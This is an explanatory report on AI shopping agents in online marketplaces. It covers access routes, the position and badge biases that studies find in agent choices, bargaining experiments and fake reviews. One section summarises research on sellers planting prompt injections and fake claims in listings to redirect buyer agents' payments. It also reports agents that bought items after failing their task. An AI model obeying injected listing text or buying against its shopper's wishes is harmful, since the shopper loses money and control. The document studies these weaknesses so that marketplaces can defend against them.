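# How online marketplaces can govern AI agents that buy and sell

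## Agents that buy and sell, and how marketplaces keep order

An online marketplace, or platform, is a site where independent sellers trade with buyers under the operator's rules. Examples include eBay, Etsy and Facebook Marketplace. Amazon and Walmart also host independent sellers, but sell their own stock too. Marketplaces developed to serve people using screens. Some customers have been AI agents since 2025, and to a greater extent since September 2026.

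An AI agent (agent for short) is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and can act, for example by bidding, messaging or paying. A chatbot that only recommends a pair of ski gloves is not an agent. An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. For example, a shopper who tells an agent to find a used film camera for under $150 is that agent's principal. The shop selling the camera is also a principal if it has its own agent answer questions about the shutter.

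Buyers' agents search, compare, haggle and pay. Sellers' agents write listings, set prices and reply to messages. A marketplace operator may also run its own agent. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Silicon Santa and the art of outsourcing Christmas shopping* (2026), in November 2026 the Dutch and Belgian marketplace Bol was testing an agent that recommends items from its own catalog, and the fashion site Zalando had an assistant live in 25 markets. An operator can inspect and change whatever its own agent does, although shoppers may fairly ask whether the agent works for them or for the site. The operator has no such control over an outside agent, which another company makes and a buyer or seller brings to the marketplace.

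Some agents ask the person they act for before they pay, so that person sees the item and price before any money moves. Others could pay without asking, within limits the person set beforehand, and the person may not see the purchase until it arrives. Approval can become a weaker check when agents ask too often. According to the trade site PPC Land, the designers of Meta's agent Muse limited approval requests to actions that are hard to undo, because people who get a prompt at every step learn to approve everything.

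### Muse

Meta's Muse turned the buyer's agent into a mass product. It launched in the United States on September 8, 2026, and two weeks later it ranked first in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT (CBS News, *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*). It passed 10 million users about six weeks after its North American launch, and roughly a quarter of them shopped with it, according to the technology desk of the Chinese portal Phoenix (凤凰网科技, *美国AI代理购物迎来“黑五”大考*, 2026). Muse carries no advertising, and most people can stay on the free tier; subscriptions cost $20 or $100 a month (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). Muse launched in the UK on November 24. By then, OpenAI had announced rival agents named "dots" (Bisaha, *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*, 2026).

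Users write to Muse in everyday language, in its app or in WhatsApp. Each user's Muse runs on a virtual machine, a private computer in Meta's data center, with its own browser, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Sentinel, a second program on the same machine, must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Muse can use stored passwords and card numbers without seeing them. At checkout, Muse stops and asks the user to approve each purchase, even if the user has connected the store and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, then generates a card number that works once.

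These safeguards all protect the user, but they give a seller no information about who they are dealing with. The user may also be the one selling. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) lists selling a car for more money among the things Muse can help with, so one product can serve either side of a trade.

### One purchase, from search to refund

Search engines, browsers and phone lines are all designed for a person reading a screen at human speed, as PYMNTS observed in *Startups Raise $515 Million to Build AI Agents Their Own Internet* (2026). So are the tools that marketplaces use to keep order. This is easiest to see by following one purchase, that of the used film camera.

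The buyer first needs an account, which requires an email address and often a phone number or a card. A seller may also have to show identity papers, then spend months earning a good record. This effort makes people careful with their accounts. Software can fill in sign-up forms automatically, so one party can easily run hundreds of accounts in secret (Sybil accounts). Honest outside agents create a different problem because they sign in as their principals, so a single account has two users and the marketplace knows about only one of them.

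A search for the camera might return 400 listings, which the marketplace ranks. A person looks at one or two screens at most, so the marketplace can mildly punish a seller who ships late by ranking the shop lower, which reduces its sales without banning it. Sellers will also pay for the top places because buyers see so few listings. An agent can read all 400, so a lower rank hurts a seller less, though the agent won't necessarily weigh every listing evenly. Agents are also less susceptible to advertisements made for people, according to the American radio program Marketplace in *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026).

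Review systems rely on most reviewers having bought the item and few other people bothering to make up an opinion. The effort of writing fake reviews was always a weak defense, because dishonest sellers could pay others to write them, but each fake still cost money. With a language model, a seller can produce a hundred plausible reviews for almost nothing.

The buyer now messages the seller to ask about the shutter and offers $120. Marketplaces can let strangers message each other for free because hardly anyone has the patience to haggle with fifty sellers at once, but an agent can do it. Muse can already haggle on Facebook Marketplace, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. If a few thousand shoppers tell their agents to haggle with fifty sellers each, the owner of one camera may be flooded with offers from buyers who will mostly choose something else.

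Once the two sides agree on a price, the camera goes into the buyer's cart. Some sites then place a hold on it, which takes it off sale for a short time. A ten-minute hold gives a slow typist time to check out. An agent that can check out in seconds doesn't need that time, but it could use holds to keep five cameras off sale while it compares them, renewing each hold as it lapses.

At checkout, the site shows the total and any warnings that apply, such as no returns, sold for parts, or ships from abroad. Pressing the button counts as evidence that the buyer read them. When an agent presses it, the person may have seen only a short approval card in another company's app, and the seller has to trust that the agent had permission to buy this camera at this price.

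If the camera arrives with a sticking shutter, the buyer opens a dispute, and the marketplace compares the listing, the messages and the tracking record. This works when the dispute is about what the seller promised. But if the camera matches its listing and takes a film size the shopper never wanted, the mistake arose somewhere between the shopper and the agent. Courtney Robinson of the finance platform Akoya said at a panel in June 2026 that no standard settled who should bear the loss in such cases (Kahn, 2026, *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*). Agents also make it easier to complain, which used to take the buyer an evening. Muse can work through a seller's returns portal once its user approves. This helps buyers with real grievances, but it will probably bring marketplaces more claims, both valid and invalid.

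Suspension is the last resort, and it depends on the first tool because losing an account hurts only if a new one is hard to get. It also works poorly against outside agents. If a marketplace suspends the shopper whose agent pestered two hundred sellers, the same software keeps running on every other customer's account. The marketplace can instead block the software entirely, as Amazon has done with Muse.

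### Three routes to a listing

How much of this a marketplace can see or control depends on how the agent accesses the site. Some agents, such as the one in Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, operate the browser on the shopper's device. They use the shopper's internet connection and login, and their clicks can look to the site much like the shopper's.

Muse mostly uses a second route, a browser in the cloud. The agent opens the same pages and fills in the same forms as a person would, but from a data center. This works on almost any site, but it is slow and often fails. When one user wanted windshield wipers, Muse failed to buy them from the car-parts chain AutoZone, waited 17 hours, and then suggested that the user order from Amazon, according to 凤凰网科技. To sellers, an agent that types card details into a form "looks like the spam bots they have been fighting for years", the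 commerce writer Brent Peterson said in a discussion quoted by PPC Land. Amazon's block suggests that a large site can recognize one famous agent, but sellers lack a general way to tell a customer's agent from a scraper, a program that copies listings in bulk.

The third route is a structured interface. An agent might request cameras under $150 and receive their price, condition and stock as data instead of a web page. It sends its order in the same form. OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol and Google's Universal Commerce Protocol are two shared formats for this. Walmart has built its own gateway, which receives the shopper's request and returns items that Walmart's system picks. With a structured interface, the marketplace still controls how items are ranked, how fast agents can act and which agents are admitted. On Shopify, which supplies the software behind many online shops, an agent's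 maker needs approval from Shopify and then from each merchant. The developer Manil Uppal says this in effect favors the largest companies. Few sites offered a structured interface early in 2026. In May, the firm Originality.ai scanned more than three million websites and found 26 that carried files for Google's protocol.

One agent can use more than one route to check out. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur who inspected Muse's code on launch day, found three: an automated browser for any site, a data connection for Shopify stores, and Link for sites that already use Stripe.

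Agent orders have moved toward the routes that marketplaces control least. *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that, among the merchants Forter covers, store pages carried 15% of agent orders in the week of September 7 and 80% in the week of November 23. Forter sells fraud prevention, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the direction fits the timing of Muse, which accounted for 53% of the agent orders in late November. The 80% may be somewhat high, because Forter counts all of Muse's orders under store pages, while Kaziukėnas found two structured paths in the code.

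### How much agents were buying by late 2026

Published figures range from very large to very small, mostly because they count different things. The largest figures count clicks. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to US retail sites from AI services on Cyber Monday, November 30, 2026, were 91% higher than the year before. These visitors were people who followed a link from a chatbot or an AI browser, and they were more likely to buy than other visitors. The figure shows how many shoppers consult AI but doesn't count orders that agents placed.

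Agents placed few orders. Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2025, according to the *New York Times*, as cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). The article compares this with the $40 billion in total payments that Stripe processed over the same days, which puts the agents' share at 0.05%. A second estimate gives agents 0.4% of the world's online purchases and 0.2% of their value, but 凤凰网科技, which relayed it from the technology site The Next Web, didn't make clear who produced it.

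Firms that sell bot detection and fraud prevention publish much larger numbers. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders in Cyber Week 2026 as in the 2025 peak season. Cheq, which verifies shopping agents, recorded a hundredfold rise in agent traffic over 45 days, as Angelo (2026) reported in *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season*. Both companies earn more when merchants worry about agents. The multiples may well be right, and Forter separates orders placed by agents from clicks referred by AI, but the baseline was very low and predates Muse.

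The estimates also differ on the size of a typical order. If agents make 0.4% of purchases and 0.2% of spending, their average order is half the usual size. Forter puts the average agent order at $218, against $98 for direct purchases. The two estimates cannot both describe the same market. The safest reading is that agents placed well under 1% of online orders in late 2026, up from near zero a year earlier. These figures cover all kinds of online shops, and nobody has published separate ones for marketplaces.

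Limited access and low trust held the number down. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults had used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle a transaction.

### Four kinds of damage

Agents can make worse choices for buyers, either by mistake or because someone steers them. 凤凰网科技 reported that when Visa gave 15 shopping tasks to 22 AI models, 42.8% of the runs failed, and in 54% of those failures the model decided to buy anyway. Agents can also fill a marketplace with false information, such as invented reviews and listings for goods that do not exist. Sellers' pricing agents can raise prices above competitive levels. Agents' searches, messages and holds can cause congestion that crowds out everyone else.

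Only the first of these grows in proportion to the number of shoppers who use agents. A single operator can run a campaign of fake reviews. Prices can rise when the few sellers of a product all let software set their prices, whether the buyers are people or agents. A few hundred agents can overwhelm a sale of a few hundred concert tickets. A marketplace where agents place one order in 250 may therefore already have trouble in some areas.

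## How AI agents choose products and bargain

When an agent chooses badly, the buyer it acts for loses money, and the seller with the better or cheaper product loses a sale. Researchers can seldom tell from real orders why an agent picked one listing over another, because the listings differ in price, rating and position on the page all at once. They have therefore built artificial shops where they can change each of these separately.

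### What moves an agent's choice

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in a mock online shop called ACES. An agent receives a request for, say, a mousepad, sees eight products in two rows of four, and picks one. Between trials, the researchers shuffle the products and randomly change their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also randomly label products as "sponsored", as an "Overall Pick" endorsed by the marketplace, or as low in stock. Because the products are placed at random, if a mousepad sells better in the top row, the row must be the cause.

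The team collected nearly 4,000 choices from each of three 2025 AI models and fitted a conditional logit model, a standard economic model of choices among several options. Each product's score, V, is the sum of the effects of position, badges, rating, the logarithms of price and number of reviews, and a constant for that product. The chance that the agent picks a product is e^V for that product divided by the sum of e^V over all eight products.

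The scores can be used to express any advantage as a price. With Claude Sonnet 4, the top row adds 1.224 to a product's score, and price contributes −1.623 times its logarithm. A seller whose product moves from the second row to the top row can therefore multiply its price by e^(1.224/1.623), or about 2.1, and keep the same chance of a sale. The table uses the published coefficients to show the price increase that would cancel each advantage.

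| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| From second row to top row | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all preferred cheaper, better rated and more reviewed products, and were about as sensitive to price as human shoppers. But GPT-4.1 favored products in the first column of the page, Claude Sonnet 4 the second and third, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third, so no single position is best for every agent. For a product with a 10% chance of being selected, a "sponsored" tag lowered that chance to between 7.9% and 8.9%, depending on the model. An advertiser still gains if the payment also buys a place in the top row.

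Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Also telling them to prioritize price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge, but some position bias remained.

Shopping in ACES is much simpler than real shopping. Allouah and colleagues note in slides on the project that the agent doesn't scroll, open a second page, read reviews or know anything about the shopper. They also found that newer models did better when one listing was clearly the best. When one product had a rating 0.1 higher than the rest, GPT-4o missed it 72% of the time, GPT-4.1 missed it 15% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash never missed it.

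Position bias has been harder to remove. Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues again reported position effects that differ between models in a later poster on the same project, which features Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. An update can reverse the bias. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash avoided the top row, while the final version preferred it.

Other studies from 2026 suggest that the bias is small in many models and very large in a few. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), an audit of hotel recommendations, found that models on average picked a hotel 3.7 percentage points less often when it was listed fifth than when it was listed first, but one older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave the first position an advantage of about 26 points. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose among New York hotels and showed them every choice in both orders. Five small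 models took the first option 88% to 100% of the time. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that position affected the final choice mainly when the models did little reasoning. For comparison, order shifted people's choices by only 4 points in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025). An agent's bias thus depends on its model and on how much reasoning its maker pays for, and a marketplace may not know either of these.

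Agents that read every option carefully can still have different preferences. On identical tasks in Kireyev's test, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and the small model Phi-4 Mini at $393. Models from the same company also differ. GPT-5.4 would pay $107 for an extra point of review score, while GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest version, would pay $500. These preferences aren't mistakes, but the shopper didn't choose them. A company that moves its users to a cheaper model may unintentionally change how much they spend on hotels.

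### Listings written for agents

Sellers usually can't choose their place on the page, but they do write their own listings. Allouah and colleagues tested how much changing a product's description affects its sales. They first measured how often each of eight products sold over 200 trials. They then gave a second model a picture of the page, one product's features and every product's share of sales, and asked it to rewrite that product's description without inventing features. They then repeated the 200 trials with the new description.

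The rewrites raised market share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three-quarters of them had no statistically significant effect. The rest had large effects, such as 21.8 points for a mousepad and 23.6 for a phone case. These results came from a single attempt. A seller who can query the same model at will could try dozens of versions and keep the best, so a fixed bias is easier to exploit than an erratic one.

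Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much more a product can cost when a single sentence is added to it and still be chosen by AI models. They showed models two products with matching prices, ratings and specifications, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. They balanced the order of the two products because models tended to favor the first. Across 113,472 trials with headphones and coffee machines, products with any of six kinds of added text won at least 95% of choices at equal prices. The price increase needed to bring that share down to half ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or about $2 to $21 on a $100 pair of headphones.

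Some of these sentences are informative if true, but an agent usually can't check a claim like "chosen by over 10,000 customers". Fake reviews exploit the same weakness. Other sentences only rephrase a fact. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" means the same as "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", yet the first wording supported one of the largest premiums. Honest sellers can also gain from such wording, so banning false claims wouldn't remove the problem.

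### Instructions hidden in listings

Prompt injection is text written so that an agent will treat it as an instruction, which goes beyond persuasion. The attack is possible because a language model receives the shopper's request and the seller's listing in the same stream of text and has to infer which parts to obey. A dishonest seller can make part of a product description look like a message from the marketplace or the agent's maker. An agent that is fooled may buy that seller's product, or avoid a rival's, regardless of what the shopper asked for.

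*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this works. In its simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, buyers' agents search, ask questions and pay, and businesses' agents answer and make offers. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with live music. If the order lacks anything the customer requires, it has no value. Otherwise, the customer's benefit is a fixed value minus the price paid.

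In the manipulation tests, a business added fake awards, invented popularity claims, scare stories about rivals, or a milder or stronger prompt injection to its description. It could receive up to three payments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost everything. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the dishonest business usually averaged less than one payment, although a restaurant using the stronger injection averaged 1.6 from Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent all their payments to the dishonest business when it used an injection. The two open models were also swayed by fake awards and popularity claims.

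Bansal and colleagues compared models rather than defenses, so using a more resistant model is the only protection with measured results here. They tested only a few fixed attacks on models from 2025, and a real attacker would keep adjusting the text until something worked. A marketplace can screen descriptions for text addressed to agents before publishing them, and it can put the seller's words in a field marked as untrusted. Muse requires the shopper's approval at checkout, but this catches a wrong purchase only if the shopper notices it, and a shopper who never saw the rival's listing has little reason to object.

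### The first offer usually wins

Buyers' agents in Magentic Marketplace also favored the first offer they received, so even an honest business could profit by making its offer first. With every model, the first offer won between 60% and 100% of the time, while the third rarely won. GPT-4.1 was the most willing to compare offers, but when hiring contractors it still took the first in 60% of cases and the third in only 13%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was hard to manipulate, accepted the first offer every time in some tests.

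These figures show which sellers won, but not how much buyers lost. A buyer loses nothing by taking the first of three equally good offers. The harm comes later, when businesses learn that faster replies bring in more orders than lower prices or better menus, and spend their money on speed instead.

When Bansal and colleagues increased the search results from three businesses to a hundred, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. The researchers suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses clutter the text the agent works from and lead to poor early offers that the agent accepts.

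Selling agents can be just as hasty. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an agent selling an item listed at $34.99 received opening bids between $9.00 and $10.50 from three buyers. It pursued the highest bidder and never spoke to the other two. The highest bidder could pay at most $25.40, while one of the others had a budget of $40.11. After training on negotiations, the agent offered all three buyers the list price before committing to one. Developers therefore seem able to train out this haste, at least in simple markets.

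*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) tested GPT and Gemini models and found that higher opening prices from the seller generally led to higher final prices. Buyers paid less on average when they made the first offer. Smaller models sometimes conceded for no reason. One buyer cut its bid from $480 to $450, then went back up to $480 before agreeing.

### When one side has the stronger agent

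These bargains all involved invented people and goods, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real ones. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office each received $100 and told Claude, in an interview of under ten minutes, what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without checking back with them. The short interviews left gaps in what the agents knew, and one agent bought a snowboard identical to the one its employee already owned.

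Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The employees met to exchange goods only for the deals made in one of the all-Opus markets, where agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

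Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku in both selling and buying. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each gap is about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. A broken folding bike, with the same owner and the same buyer, went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Some employees told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices.

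People hardly noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 being fair to both, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance.

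The sample was small, and the volunteers all worked at an AI company and were trading cheap used goods with colleagues. The experiment can still show that the model made a difference within this group, because Anthropic assigned the models at random and compared the same people and items across markets. Prices exist only for completed deals, so if Opus was better at finding keen buyers, the estimate may overstate its skill at haggling. The experiment can't show how large the gap would be among strangers selling cars, or between agents from different companies.

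The evidence on fairness is weaker than the evidence on price. Only 52 people finished the survey, too few to rule out a modest difference in satisfaction. An average near 4 could also come from averaging deals that were unfair in opposite directions, and few people would notice a $2.50 difference on a used item with no shop price to compare it with. Even so, a marketplace shouldn't count on complaints to reveal that some agents get their users worse deals, and would have to compare prices across agents itself.

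### What a buyer's agent gives away

A buyer bargains better when the seller doesn't know the most the buyer would pay. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) tested whether an agent can keep this limit secret. A buyer's agent discussed five pairs of headphones, priced from $49.99 to $399.99, with a seller's agent. In half of the 720 conversations, the buyer's agent had only a description of the shopper, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or a serious audiophile. In the other half, it had a maximum budget between $50 and $500 and instructions not to reveal it. A third agent then read the conversation and estimated the most the shopper would pay.

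When the agent had a description of the shopper, the estimate rose by $1.00 for every extra dollar the shopper was meant to be willing to spend, compared with only 21 cents when the agent had a secret budget. The researchers then deleted every mention of the shopper's job, possessions and way of life from the conversations based on descriptions. The estimate still rose by 93 cents, because the way the agent shopped gave clues. The student's agent hesitated over a $40 difference, while the audiophile's asked about technical specifications and didn't object to a price of $399.99. Alavi and Nozari use the term "role coherence" for this tendency of an agent to behave like the person it has read about, which reveals what that person can afford.

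The result needs some caution because the researchers decided what each imaginary shopper would pay rather than asking real shoppers. Claude Haiku 4.5 also played all the parts, and a model may be able to interpret its own behavior easily. The estimates were off by $48 on average, and no seller in the experiment used them to raise a price. But a selling agent that haggles could use such estimates to charge more.

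Alavi and Nozari argue that no instruction to the agent can prevent this leak, because the behavior that causes it also makes the agent helpful. They propose an intermediary that hides who the buyer is, rotating profiles, or aggregation across buyers, all of which make the service less personal. Their comparison suggests a simpler partial remedy, which is for shoppers to give the agent a price limit and a list of features instead of personal details, though the agent will then be less able to judge what suits them. Fixed prices also help, since a seller who charges everyone the same can use the information only to steer a shopper toward a more expensive model.

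### What marketplaces can change

A marketplace can't fix other companies' agents, but it controls much of what they see and when. The simplest change is to shuffle the order of listings. This spreads the advantage of a good position among sellers, but it doesn't make the agent choose better, because an agent that always takes the first option would then be picking at random. Shuffling the whole catalog would do harm, because agents rely on good search. In Magentic Marketplace, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when they received the three best matches. It makes more sense to rank by relevance first and shuffle only the listings that fit about equally well, though the marketplace would then have fewer top places to sell to advertisers.

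Giving agents structured product data does not reliably remove position bias. Allouah and colleagues repeated their test with a plain list of data fields instead of a web page. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 still favored the first product, and Gemini 2.5 Flash still favored the third. The "Overall Pick" badge had a stronger effect than before. By the same calculation as in the table above, it could offset a 168% price increase with Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 92% on the web page. This may be partly because the instructions told the agent to consider special tags. Whatever the cause, a marketplace that awards such a badge carelessly, or sells it, can mislead many buyers at once.

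Structured data is useful mainly because it leaves sellers less room for persuasion and hidden instructions. For example, if the marketplace reports every product's return rate in the same form, a seller gains nothing by restating it as the share of buyers who keep the item. Titles and descriptions would still need screening because they would contain the seller's own words.

The marketplace can collect offers for a set time and deliver them together in random order. A minute might be enough for a lunch order, and an hour for a used camera. A business that answers in two seconds would then have no advantage over one that takes thirty. Bansal and colleagues didn't test this rule, but one of their results suggests it could work. When GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash saw three identical businesses in one list of search results, they chose each about equally often. The same models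 strongly favored the first offer when offers came in one at a time.

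## Fake reviews and seller fraud

The AI shoppers in the ACES tests all favored products with higher ratings and more reviews, much as people do. Reviews matter because the buyer and seller are strangers, and only the seller of a used film camera knows before the sale whether its shutter sticks. Reviews let earlier customers warn later ones with little effort and give the seller a reason to describe the camera honestly, but fake reviews undermine both benefits.

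### How a seller buys a review

The trade in fake reviews predates language models. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. Between October 2019 and June 2020, the assistants identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying five-star reviews. On an average day in 2020, the team found 23 such groups with about 16,000 members each, though some people belonged to several.

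A seller posts a photo of a product, such as a humidifier. An interested member messages the seller, who replies with search words instead of a link to avoid alerting Amazon. The member finds the humidifier, buys it at full price, waits about ten days and posts a five-star review, ideally a long one with photos. The seller then refunds the price through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller also offered a cash commission, averaging $6.24. Because the purchase is real, Amazon labels the review "Verified Purchase".

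The seller's main cost for a fake review is the product. He et al. calculate the cost of one review as P(1 − λ + τ + F + c), plus any commission. P is the price, λ the seller's gross margin as a share of the price, τ sales tax (6.56%), F PayPal's fee (2.9%) and c Amazon's cut (8% in many categories). For an item that costs $15 to make and sells for $25, λ is 0.4 and a review costs about $19. Each extra sale to a genuine customer earns P(λ − c), or $8, so the review pays for itself after 2.4 such sales. If the item cost $20 to make, the seller would need 8.1 extra sales. Fake reviews are therefore most profitable for goods that cost little to make relative to their price.

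After recruiting began, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled, and their average rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5. Sales rose from about 16 units a week to roughly 20. Some of this could have come from price cuts and advertising, which often started at the same time. To isolate the effect of the reviews, the researchers used a purge in March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. Seventy-four products had started recruiting around then and gained almost no reviews from it. Relative to them, the other products' sales rank improved by about 31%. (The paper gives 45.5%, which is the same gap measured from the lower rank number.)

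Once the sellers stopped buying reviews, sales and ratings fell, and the share of one-star reviews rose. Two months after recruiting ended, more than a fifth of new ratings were one-star for products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when it began. This is evidence against the theory that good sellers buy fake reviews to get a new product noticed. One-star reviews are an imperfect measure of harm, since some buyers may leave them to correct an inflated average, but they suggest that many customers got less than they expected.

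Shopping agents could make fake-review campaigns more profitable. In the study, the median product had 45 reviews when its seller was first seen recruiting reviewers, and the mean rating was 4.4. Nine five-star reviews would raise a product with those figures to 4.5 and would cost about $174 for the $25 item above. In the ACES tests, a gain of that size offset a substantial price increase.

### What language models change

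Sellers who use real purchases to post fake reviews still have to pay for the products, so having a language model write the reviews saves them little. It matters more on sites that accept reviews without proof of purchase, where writing was a larger part of the cost.

In September 2026, Singapore's competition regulator described how one man had sold fake reviews to about 100 businesses, including hair studios, restaurants and funeral services, according to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026). Packages cost 139 to 219 Singapore dollars. He used generative AI to vary the sentences, add local details and introduce small flaws. A dashboard drew further details from each client's genuine four- and five-star Google reviews. Some of the fakes began with doubts about the business and ended with a happy customer. He also promised to replace deleted reviews, up to 30%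 of the order.

Even so, he recruited people on Telegram and paid them to post the text. A thousand reviews from one new account would fool nobody, even if the text varied, and accounts with a believable past are scarce. The Amazon sellers accepted only reviewers with a history of earlier reviews for this reason. Agents could make such accounts easier to get by running many of them for months, buying small items and leaving moderate reviews before posting any fakes. The Singapore case doesn't show agents doing this, because people did the posting.

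Some sellers instead post fake reviews under the names of real customers. CCCS, the same Singapore regulator, reported in *Action Taken Against Lambency Detailing for AI-Generated Fake Reviews on Sgcarmart.com* (2025) that a car-detailing firm had posted fake five-star reviews for two years. A customer complained after finding one under her own name, and the regulator then confirmed with seven other customers that the same had happened to them.

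When reviews take little effort to write, it also becomes easier to attack a competitor. "The Market for Fake Reviews", by Sherry He and colleagues, explains that fake negative reviews are unattractive on Amazon because the attacker has to buy the rival's product and gets no refund. On a site that doesn't verify purchases, the attacker needs only accounts and text.

### How common fake reviews are

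The available counts of fake reviews don't separate those written by AI models from those written by people. The review site Trustpilot removed 7.8 million fake reviews, more than one in ten of the reviews it received in 2025, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). That count leaves out fakes the company missed and includes any honest reviews it removed by mistake. A 2023 study for the UK government estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping sites was probably fake.

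Evidence on writing tools suggests that there are many fake reviews but doesn't settle the number either. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that some subscribers to the writing service Rytr had generated tens of thousands of reviews, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. The allegation doesn't show how many of these reviews the subscribers posted, and a review does no harm until someone posts it.

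An AI-written review can be honest. A buyer who struggles with English might give a model three honest remarks about a humidifier and post the paragraph it produces. The people in the Facebook groups wrote their fake reviews themselves, so a marketplace that deleted all AI-written text would remove the buyer's review and keep theirs.

### Can anyone spot them?

People do little better than guess at spotting AI-written reviews when they have only the text and the product page. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested 288 UK adults on 25 human-written Amazon reviews of home and kitchen goods and 25 written by ChatGPT o1, which was told to keep the tone casual, vary the length and include typos. Participants were right 50.8% of the time. They caught 35.8% of the AI-written reviews and wrongly flagged 34.2% of the human ones.

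Seven AI models did no better on the same reviews. On average they detected only 9% of the AI-written ones, because most models labeled nearly every review as real. ChatGPT o1 identified its own writing once in 75 attempts. DeepSeek-R1 detected 31% of the AI-written reviews but also flagged 61% of the human ones.

These were general-purpose models from early 2025, and 50 reviews is a small test. Software trained to detect AI text may do better. Meng and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which a trained detector performed well where people had failed, but also later work suggesting that detectors fail when the model that wrote the text is unknown. The later work is closer to what a marketplace faces, since a dishonest seller can use any model. The economist Brett Hollenbeck, who co-wrote the Amazon study, says in Nautilus' *How can we spot fake product reviews?* that many text-based methods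 work poorly because paid reviewers have a strong incentive to write reviews that pass the filter.

Researchers also struggle to find reviews they know to be honest. *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection* (2021) warns that some of the Amazon reviews it treated as truthful may have been deceptive. The same could be true of the 25 human-written reviews in the UK test.

Even an accurate detector flags many honest reviews when fakes are rare. Suppose a marketplace receives 10,000 reviews, of which 200 are AI-written fakes and the rest are honest. At the UK participants' error rates, it would catch 72 fakes and flag 3,352 honest reviews. A much better hypothetical detector, which caught 90% of fakes and wrongly flagged only 2% of honest reviews, would catch 180 fakes but also flag 196 honest reviews, so more than half of the reviews it flagged would be honest.

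| 10,000 reviews | Fakes caught | Honest reviews flagged | Honest share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 fakes, UK participants' error rates | 72 | 3,352 | 98% |
| 200 fakes, better detector | 180 | 196 | 52% |
| 1,000 fakes, better detector | 900 | 180 | 17% |

The last row shows why it helps to search where fakes are common. A marketplace can run the detector on listings that already look suspicious, such as those with a sudden burst of praise, and examine flagged reviews more closely instead of deleting them automatically.

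### Checks that don't depend on the text

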